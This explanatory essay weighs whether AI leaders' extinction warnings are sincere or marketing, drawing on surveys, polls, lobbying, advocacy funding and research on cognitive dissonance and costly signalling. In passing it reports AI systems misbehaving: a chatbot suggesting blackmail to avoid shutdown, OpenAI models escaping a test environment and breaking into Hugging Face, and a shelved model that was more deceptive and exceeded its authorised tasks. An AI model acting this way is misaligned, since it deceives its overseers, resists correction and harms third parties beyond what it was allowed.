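The marketing charge is hardest to apply to people who would gain little from a rise in AI companies' share prices, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their views may be unusual, so surveys of the whole field are useful. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. In a similar 2022 survey, the typical answer was also 5%, but 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI.

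Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions promote the idea that AI threatens human existence. The organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (roughly 14%) responded. If researchers who found the subject silly were more likely to ignore the invitation, the true median is below 5%.

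Some of the survey's respondents probably work for AI companies, so not all of them are disinterested. But the hundreds of researchers who gave 5% or more can't all have been promoting Anthropic's shares. The survey also suggests that the typical researcher is less worried than Hubinger, who put the risk above 10% within ten years, while the survey's 5% has no time limit.

Marks wrote that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A critic might take this as support for the marketing charge, since senior employees usually own more shares. But senior employees also know more about the companies' plans, and some joined early because they already feared AI. We can't tell from Marks's remark which explanation is right.

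What people say in private would be a better guide to whether they believe the warnings, because it does little for the share price. In about 2023, an employee of a leading company who had discussed the subject "in very private settings" told a journalist that the concern was usually genuine. But this is the word of one anonymous person who worked in the industry.

### Regulation that suits the companies asking for it

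In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes several ways to profit from fear of AI. He says companies training large models have pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including those who publish their models for anyone to use. Companies can also present themselves as the safe alternative to dangerous rivals, and entrepreneurs can start businesses that help others comply with new rules. He thinks one prominent backer of Senate Bill 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, had a conflict of interest because of such a business.

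The usual reply is that AI companies mostly fight proposed regulation. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's opposition would be odd if it had been warning about AI in order to get regulation.

The reply clears OpenAI of one charge but exposes it to another. When a company describes a danger and then lobbies against rules to reduce it, critics gain some of the specific evidence of bad faith that the regulation charge usually lacks. OpenAI may have sincerely thought the bill was badly written. To judge that, we would need to know whether the company proposed a stricter alternative or simply wanted to avoid regulation.

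Political spending is also fairly good evidence against the charge that warnings are marketing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes super PACs (groups that spend money to influence elections) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. These groups attack "doomers" for impeding American progress and for promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. If OpenAI's political staff thought fear of extinction was good for business, it would make little sense for them to support a campaign against the people who spread it. But OpenAI's support for the campaign is hard to reconcile with Altman's signature on a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority.

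Anthropic has been more willing to ask for rules. It says governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. This has made it enemies among the super PACs and in the White House, where David Sacks accused it of fear-mongering. But an insincere company could accept those enemies if the rules hurt its competitors more than itself. A safety audit that costs $20 million would barely matter to a company worth $2 trillion, but it could ruin a start-up with $30 million in the bank. A limit on the most powerful models would affect Anthropic before almost anyone else, so supporting one would be much better evidence of sincerity than supporting audits.

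A coordinated slowdown could also be profitable. Benton notes that companies that agreed to restrain themselves would currently risk breaking antitrust law. Such laws exist because competitors can make more money by agreeing to hold back than by competing. If all the leading companies slowed down, each could spend less on computing power without losing its place to the others. A leader who didn't fear extinction might therefore still call for a slowdown to avoid bankruptcy.

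Ng writes that the motives behind any specific person's actions are "hard to guess", so he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. That is sensible, because an audit that would ruin start-ups would do so whether or not its supporters are sincere.

Critics sometimes add that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, such as repeating human prejudices. If so, companies would have another reason to encourage such talk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, who saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk didn't distract people from present harms. The experiments measured only the public's reactions, so lawmakers with little time could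 still neglect one problem for the other.

### People who feared AI and helped to build it

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the people who feared AI did more than anyone to start the race to build it. In the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres asks why they founded and funded the companies they now describe as a threat to everyone alive.

Torres lists many examples. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, has called AI "by far the biggest risk" of this century. He invested early in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led a $124 million funding round that helped Anthropic get started. Musk signed the March 2023 open letter asking companies to pause for at least six months, and announced his own AI company, xAI, about four months later. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, a conference where Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010. Hassabis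 then approached another of its founders, the billionaire Peter Thiel, who gave him $1.85 million to start DeepMind.

These examples are meant to embarrass the people who give warnings, but they are also the best evidence that many of those people are sincere. Legg wrote on the forum LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", when DeepMind was a year old and had no product to advertise. Altman published his warning before he co-founded OpenAI. Benton says that Hubinger was working on these problems long before there was money in them. Warnings posted on obscure forums in 2011 are unlikely to have been part of a plan to sell AI in 2026.

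Altman's early posts make it unlikely that he invented his fear of AI to sell shares, but they don't show what he thinks now. He may have been afraid in 2015, lost his fear as OpenAI grew, and found it useful to sound afraid again in 2026.

Torres also offers an explanation that assumes the founders were sincere. Many of them thought that somebody would eventually build powerful AI, and that they would do it more safely than others. Musk could have reasoned this way when nobody paused. But a man who only wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up would also have signed the letter and started a company, so Musk's signature is very weak evidence that he was sincere.

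The stronger part of Torres's argument is about judgement. Torres compares these people to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then says everyone will drown unless he becomes captain. If their fear led them to start the race they feared, we have reason to doubt their next plan, however sincere they are. Torres concludes that governments should stop listening to them altogether. That goes too far, because someone who helped build a company may know a lot about its dangers even if founding it was a mistake.

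### What companies have paid for safety

Defenders of the companies also point out that the companies spend money on safety and sometimes delay products. Under the separation condition, this is good evidence of sincerity only if a company that didn't fear AI wouldn't have done the same.

Safety research is often weak evidence of sincerity because it also helps the business. Much of it teaches models to follow instructions and avoid deceiving people, and customers want both. Nolan reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models usually seem better at doing what users intend. If they are right, much of the spending pays for itself. A well-known safety team also attracts researchers who might otherwise refuse to join.

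Work on controlling AI much smarter than people is more revealing, since no customer needs it yet. OpenAI gave this task to Jan Leike's team, which struggled to get the computing power it had been promised. OpenAI may have meant the promise and broken it under pressure from competitors, or it may have made the promise to impress people.

OpenAI also paused some of its own work in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

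These pauses wasted expensive computing time, but a company that didn't fear human extinction would also have had reasons to pause. OpenAI's models had already broken into another company's systems. Any business would want to find out how that happened before it happened again, if only because the next victim might sue. The first pause was also narrow. OpenAI told reporters that it began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, ten days after announcing that pause.

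In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) adds that, according to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

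This probably cost OpenAI more than the pauses did, because it gave up sales of a finished product in a very competitive market. But customers don't want to be deceived either, and a model that goes beyond its instructions could delete a client's files or expose the client's secrets.

The decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's motives if the faults would have been obvious. Almost any company would have held the model back if customers would have noticed the faults within days, but a company that cared only about sales would have been tempted to release it if only OpenAI's own tests could detect them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of companies that feared extinction would have shelved the model, and 60% of companies that feared only lawsuits and angry customers. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI feared extinction should then raise that to about 57%.

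A sacrifice would be more revealing if neither customers nor courts had given the company any reason to make it. For example, the company could decline to train a more powerful model while its existing models were selling well and causing no trouble.

### Money on the advocates' side

People who campaign against dangerous AI also receive money. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on existential-risk non-profits and grants. Some groups have recently begun to pay for popular videos. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, has funded 30 such projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced creators if 60% of what they make in that time is about AI's effects on society.

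Paying creators is an effective way to reach people. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One of its paid collaborations drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

A paid video is poor evidence of what its presenter believes, since someone pretending to believe its message would take the money too. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He has no need to pretend, because he says he wants his viewers to hear a variety of opinions. But a viewer who assumed from the episode that Green was frightened would be wrong.

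People can gain attention by exaggerating even when nobody pays them to. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and it then reached 10 million views. The murder was in Anthropic's own paper, but he gained the audience by putting the most frightening detail available in the title. Ng says he has seen people make mild warnings, enjoy the praise and become more alarmist over time. People who change in this way may come to believe their stronger warnings.

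Advocates who need an AI company's cooperation, or hope to work at one, have a reason to tone down their warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI equity to speak freely, warns that many people in the movement may be "too cozy with AI companies" to propose measures that would really hurt them. Critics who want to discount warnings because of money should therefore ask whether it gives each speaker a reason to exaggerate the risk or to understate it.

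### What Americans believe about the risk and the speakers

Before the events of September 2026, many Americans thought AI might destroy humanity, but few treated it as urgent. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

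Several national polls followed Coxon's resignation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow development but not stop it. The table gives results from three other polls. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes one that Public First ran for Politico. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises one by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC. The third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

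| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico | Same | Whether AI leaders who say AI could kill humanity believe it | About half say they do, 26% say it is marketing |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
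| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac | Same | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |

Politico's second question is the most direct evidence of how the public judges the sincerity of these warnings. About twice as many people thought AI leaders meant what they said as thought the warnings were marketing. Landymore's conclusion that the sceptics are "a loud minority" is fair, but roughly a quarter of the public chose neither answer, so only about half thought the leaders were sincere. The question also treats sincerity and marketing as alternatives, so neither answer fits someone who agrees with Serazio that a warning can be both.

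About half of Americans think AI leaders believe their own warnings, but only 24% have at least some trust in those leaders. The figures come from different polls, but the gap is too large to be sampling error. Many people must think that executives are honest about the danger but unfit to manage it. This is consistent with Torres's complaint, and it suggests that executives would not gain much trust by proving their sincerity.

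People don't have to trust the speaker to believe in the risk, either. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 47% must have held both views. They may have learned about the risk from someone else, or they may worry because they don't trust the people building AI.

The public also fears a wider range of dangers than the researchers' warnings describe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and nearly as many want the same for protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told them that his main worry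 was losing his job to self-driving lorries. Someone like him could want AI to slow down without believing the warnings about extinction.

None of these results shows whether the September warnings changed anyone's mind. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. Politico asked about AI leaders, so its poll doesn't show whether people think differently of a researcher who has quit and given up shares.

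### What persuades people that the danger is real

Advocates have tested which messages work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans about 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall and those about existential risk did worst, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six.

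Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, so their test provides little evidence about whether fear sells AI to customers or investors. People also had to rank the six themes, so someone who found them all frightening still had to put one last, and a low rank doesn't mean that she rejects the warning. The test took place nine months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and some of the answers might be different now.

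The same paper cites an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. The question was about goodwill, so a person could answer "no" and still accept that the developers believe their own warnings.

Hearing the argument at length can change people's estimates of AI risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares matched surveys that 89 of them completed before and after. Among those 89, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

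That rise looks larger than it was, because participants chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by only about 6 percentage points. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them.

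People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Soares also helped run the survey and had a book to promote. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether the audience trusted him, so we can't tell whether people responded to his arguments or to his evident conviction. But some people changed their minds even though he gave nothing up that evening.

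Two focus-group studies in July and August 2026 came closer to separating the effect of the speaker from the effect of the evidence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how a message-testing firm tested a case for regulating AI on conservative and liberal men and women. In the first round, the script gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

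For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Warnings that had sounded like fear-mongering now seemed plausible to them. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so the attack may not explain the whole change. Still, a listener who thinks Altman would say anything to sell shares can believe the attack happened without relying on his word.

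## What commitment does to the person who makes it

A listener who is certain that a speaker is sincere still does not know whether the warning is true. In December 1954 Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's student health centre, believed that a flood would devastate North America on the 21st and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. He promoted this belief so insistently that the university forced him out. The flood never came, although losing his job was good evidence that he meant what he said.

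Making a sacrifice for a belief may also affect the belief itself. Signalling theory assumes that people already hold a belief when they decide whether to make a sacrifice for it, but many psychologists think people also come to believe more firmly in things they have suffered for. If so, a researcher who resigned when she put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 20% might say 40% two years later without having learned anything new about AI.

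### Valuing what one has suffered for

According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it uncomfortable to hold conflicting thoughts and may change one of them to ease the discomfort. Effort justification is a special case, in which someone who has suffered for something disappointing may persuade herself that it was better than it was.

A club with a harsh initiation might have devoted members only because nobody else would put up with the initiation. To rule this out, Aronson and Mills, in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), randomly assigned 63 college women to one of three ways of joining a discussion group on the psychology of sex. A third had to read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter. Another third read five milder words, such as "virgin", and the rest read nothing. All then listened to a recording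 that they believed was their new group talking live. Aronson and Mills had made the recording as dull as they could, with students mumbling about the sexual behaviour of lower animals.

The women rated the discussion and the people in it on 17 scales from 0 to 15. The severe group, who had read the obscene material, gave an average of 11.5, and the other two groups gave about 10. The difference between the severe and mild groups was about 0.7 times the typical spread of individual scores. The groups were assigned at random, so greater initial enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the difference.

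Other researchers have repeated the experiment. *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) changed the procedure to rule out alternative explanations and found the effect again. In *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, Kamau tested 70 people and rewarded about half of them for finishing the task. The effect of a severe initiation depended on whether they got the reward.

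The effect looks much weaker in a real group. For *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed six classes of new members through a fraternity's ten-week induction. Members who found the induction harsher felt only slightly closer to their group, and Cimino told The Daily Texan that this effect was "dwarfed" by that of having fun (*Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities*, 2022). But all six classes joined the same fraternity, so the study can't show how they would have felt without any hazing.

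*When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) describes the largest test of dissonance theory, in which 39 laboratories asked 4,898 participants to write essays, many of which argued against the writer's own opinion. The theory predicts that people who felt free to refuse would change their minds more than those given less choice, but they didn't. The psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones replies in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) that even the participants with less choice felt fairly free, and that people did move towards the opinion they had argued for. So there is good evidence that arguing for something can change a person's mind, but it is less clear that dissonance is the reason.

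### Staying with a failing choice

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. Barry Staw introduced the idea in 1976 with an experiment in which people imagined managing a struggling company's money. Some chose which of two product lines would receive $10 million, while others read that somebody else had chosen. Everyone then learned how both lines had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two lines. People gave a failing line far more if they had chosen it themselves.

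Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated this with 365 Polish speakers and found no such effect. Participants put more money into whichever product line looked more promising. Among earlier replications, one found the effect in simulated management decisions, another did not find it in marketing, and a third found it among Germans but not among Chinese participants. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

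Staw had asked people who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, but Białek and colleagues left this step out of their Polish replication. A researcher who resigns over AI usually does write a justification, often for a very large audience, so her situation is closer to Staw's original experiment than to the replication that failed. Even so, results this uneven are a reason to look for escalation in a particular person rather than assume it.

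### The pressure on leavers and stayers

A researcher might give up her career at an AI company and tell the public why. If the next few models turn out to be easy to control, she may have to admit that she lost her salary and some of her friends for nothing. She could avoid admitting this by treating reassuring results as flukes and alarming ones as typical.

This pressure should be weaker if she never claimed to be certain. A homeowner doesn't feel foolish for buying fire insurance just because her house never burned down. Similarly, someone who resigned over a 10% chance of extinction can later decide that the danger has passed and still think she was right to leave, which would be much harder if she had resigned because she was certain of doom.

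An employee who stays has past work to justify. If she has spent three years making models more powerful, she has reason to hope the work was harmless, and her pay depends on continuing it. Yoshua Bengio has admitted to years of similar reasoning about his own research, though he had no shares in a frontier company at stake.

Dissonance theory predicts that people who are paid less to say something they don't believe will come to believe it more. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* describes a 1959 experiment in which Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person it was enjoyable. Those who got $1 later said they had enjoyed the task more than those who got $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while people who got $1 had to find another reason.

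By this logic, an engineer who openly works at an AI company for the money has little need to persuade herself that the work is safe, while an idealist who joined to protect humanity has much more need to believe she is protecting it. But high pay can still distort the engineer's judgement, because she wants to keep receiving it. So an observer can't tell from salaries alone who is most likely to be deceiving herself.

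### The failed prophecy of 1954

For decades, the best-known evidence that committed people cling to a failed belief came from Laughead's group, led by Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said extraterrestrials had told her about the flood. Festinger and two other psychologists, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the group made little effort to find converts before the date. When no saucer arrived, Martin produced a new message saying that her followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The group then began contacting newspapers. Festinger and his co-authors argued that believers who are deeply invested and have each other's support may respond to a failed prophecy by trying harder to convert others. They suggested that early Christianity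 might have spread for this reason.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this account against UFO magazines of the time and Festinger's newly unsealed papers, and found that the group had been recruiting for months. In August 1954 Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers about the prophecy. *When Prophecy Fails* claims that none of them printed his letter, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did in September. The researchers' own notes describe Laughead and another member pressing five teenage boys to accept that they were among the 144,000 people the aliens would save.

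The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry", and Martin told him that he was God's favourite son. After the saucers failed to appear, Riecken told Laughead that he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied, "I've given up just about everything. I've cut every bridge." He added that he couldn't afford to doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that.

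Laughead's reply describes effort justification almost perfectly. But he was comforting a man he took for a wavering friend, so the reply is weak evidence of what he privately thought. Within about a year he told a UFO magazine that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted. Martin told the same magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceship to pick her up. The group broke up, and none of the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings defends the prophecy.

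Kelly's evidence that the group recruited before the flood date is strong, because it comes largely from documents written at the time. His conclusion that belief in the prophecy died quickly is less secure. Martin later stopped teaching the prophecy, but that does not show when she stopped believing it, and claiming never to have expected a rescue is a way to avoid admitting a mistake. The historian Aaron Gulyas said in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. The Laugheads waited for another saucer in May 1955, relying on a different psychic's prediction.

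Dissonance theory is about people who deceive themselves, so it doesn't describe Festinger's team if, as Kelly argues, the three psychologists knew their account was false. A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on LessWrong, had joked that the team were the best example of their own theory because they responded to a failed prediction by campaigning for it.

### What still stands

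Later research has given little support to the claim that believers recruit harder after a failed prediction. Kelly cites a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group that did not find the burst of recruiting Festinger's theory predicted when the group's apocalypse didn't arrive. A Baha'i group studied in 1983 lost members and enthusiasm after a failed prediction, and two studies found that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after theirs.

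Scholars still dispute whether groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Melton, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), argued that failed prophecies tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly replies that of the five survivors Melton named, two broke up at once, one lost many members and the fate of a fourth can't be verified. He adds that researchers can easily find groups that survived and may never hear of those that collapsed. But some groups do survive, as the Jehovah's Witnesses did after several predicted dates failed.

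People can hold a belief for a while despite evidence against it. Harmon-Jones cites a 1975 experiment in which Christians read an article saying that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as genuine then expressed stronger belief that he was. Harmon-Jones also points out that Festinger's theory does not predict that believers always react this way, or that the effect lasts.

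Martin and the Laugheads gave up the date but kept the beliefs about aliens that had made it plausible. People who warn about AI may do something similar when a forecast fails, and sometimes they will be right to. An advocate who predicted catastrophe by 2030 could reasonably conclude in 2031 that she had misjudged the speed of progress but that the danger was still real. She would be in Laughead's position only if nothing that happened could lower her estimate of the danger.

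### Sacrifice as a test of membership

A group may demand sacrifices for reasons unrelated to whether its beliefs are true. In 1992 the economist Laurence Iannaccone asked why strict churches thrive even though they forbid so much that people enjoy. A church is more rewarding when everyone turns up, sings and volunteers, so half-hearted members benefit from other people's effort while contributing little. Rules about dress, diet or drink drive many of them away. The rules also make outside pleasures harder to pursue, so those who remain put more into the church.

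In a hypothetical congregation, 50 members each give ten hours a week and another 50 give two, so the average is six. If a ban on alcohol drives out the second 50, the average rises to ten and those who stay belong to a livelier church, though nobody has learned anything about God.

*Why aren't we all hutterites?* develops the related theory that religious rituals are hard-to-fake signs of commitment to a group. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested it with records of the rules and rituals of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not. Sosis also found that secular communes were as much as four times as likely as religious ones to break up in a given year.

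These are correlations, and a commune whose members were already devoted could have both imposed more rules and lasted longer. In a later study of 454 modern American communes, *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2019) found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they allowed for other factors. A commune's population, age and whether it owned its land did matter.

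If movements concerned with AI behave like the secular communes, demanding sacrifice may not help hold them together. It would still make a resignation weaker evidence of fear to outsiders, because the group's approval is a hidden reward for resigning.

### Whether demands for sacrifice favour the certain

A movement's average opinion can change without anyone changing her mind, if people with moderate estimates leave. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people who worry about AI each hold one of three estimates of the chance that it causes human extinction this century. Their movement then starts to expect every serious member to quit any job in the AI industry and campaign full time.

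| Estimate of extinction risk | Members before the demand | Share who comply | Members after the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| 40% | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| 90% | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Average estimate | 27% | | 50% |

A journalist who interviews only the 27 people who complied will get an average estimate almost twice as high as before. The members will also hear fewer objections from each other, which could raise their estimates further.

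The example assumes that people with higher estimates are much more willing to make the sacrifice. But whether someone leaves an AI company also depends heavily on whether she thinks she does more good inside it, as Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger's opposite choices suggest. If willingness to sacrifice has little to do with the estimate, the average will barely change.

There is some evidence that people who give up even an evening to hear about AI risk are far from typical. Before Nate Soares began his talk at Harvard, the median risk estimate among the listeners surveyed was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, though the two questions differed. This shows who was drawn to the talk, but it doesn't show that moderate people felt driven away from any group.

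Someone who thinks it is wrong to build powerful AI at any level of risk is unlikely to apply for a job at an AI company, so the opinions of its staff, like those of activists, are not a fair sample.

### Speaking freely after leaving

Sacrifice can free people to speak openly, a major benefit that the case against it has so far left out. An employee with $1 million in unvested shares may privately put the risk at 20% but say nothing in public, or mention a much lower figure. Once she has left and given up the shares, she can say what she thinks. Changing her mind about AI wouldn't get the money back, whereas an employee who stays has a new reason to keep quiet before every vesting date. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google so that he could speak freely, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI equity to keep the right to criticise the company.

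To an outsider, candour and effort justification can look the same, because in both cases a person sounds more worried after she resigns. Her earlier statements to friends and colleagues can help tell them apart. If she had been telling them 20% for years, leaving probably just allowed her to say it publicly. If her estimate keeps rising after she leaves and she can't name any evidence that raised it, effort justification is more likely. Coxon's reported fear of AI in 2021 counts in his favour, since a sacrifice he made in 2026 can't have caused it.

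Leaving an AI company can also give someone a new financial stake in the debate. If a former engineer joins a campaign group, her salary depends on donors fearing AI. She also loses access to unpublished results, so her inside knowledge becomes less useful as new models replace the ones she worked on.

### Checks on accuracy that don't need a sacrifice

One alternative is to look at a person's past predictions. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an advocate gives a 90% chance to each of ten events, such as a model escaping its test environment by a certain date, and six happen. Her score is 0.33. A colleague who said 60% each time scores 0.24. Someone who claimed to know nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25,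 so the advocate's confidence made her less accurate than that person, whatever she had given up for her beliefs.

Nobody can build up a record of predicting human extinction, and survival is weak evidence about moderate forecasts. If one person puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 1%, they give survival a 90% and a 99% chance, so humanity's survival should hardly change an observer's opinion of either. But survival would count roughly ten to one against someone who said 90%, compared with the person who said 1%. Nearer predictions are so useful for this reason, although a person who predicts next year's models well may still be wrong about what happens when AI surpasses humans.

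Listeners can also examine the argument. A warning usually combines claims that other people can check, such as what a model did in a test, with inferences about what more powerful models will do. A researcher's sacrifice doesn't strengthen the claims or the inferences. If she has resigned over the argument, she may not be the best judge of new evidence about it. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organisation and found conditional support for having someone other than the original decision-maker make later decisions. Before commenting on new results, an advocate could ask a colleague who has never taken a public position to assess them. An AI company could have people who didn't build a model decide whether it is safe to release.

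Agreement is most informative between people with opposing interests. Suppose a campaigner who has reason to exaggerate the risk puts it at 30%, and an employee who owns shares and has reason to play it down says 15%. If each distorts the figure as expected, the campaigner's honest estimate is below 30% and the employee's is above 15%. Money can't explain the employee's worry, though it might explain the campaigner's.

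Two advocates who agree about the risk could both be wrong, because they may have learned about AI from the same books and friends. A security engineer who had never thought about extinction, and who traced for herself how OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, would provide more independent evidence about what those models can do. So would a sceptic who expected a test to find nothing alarming but reported an alarming result.
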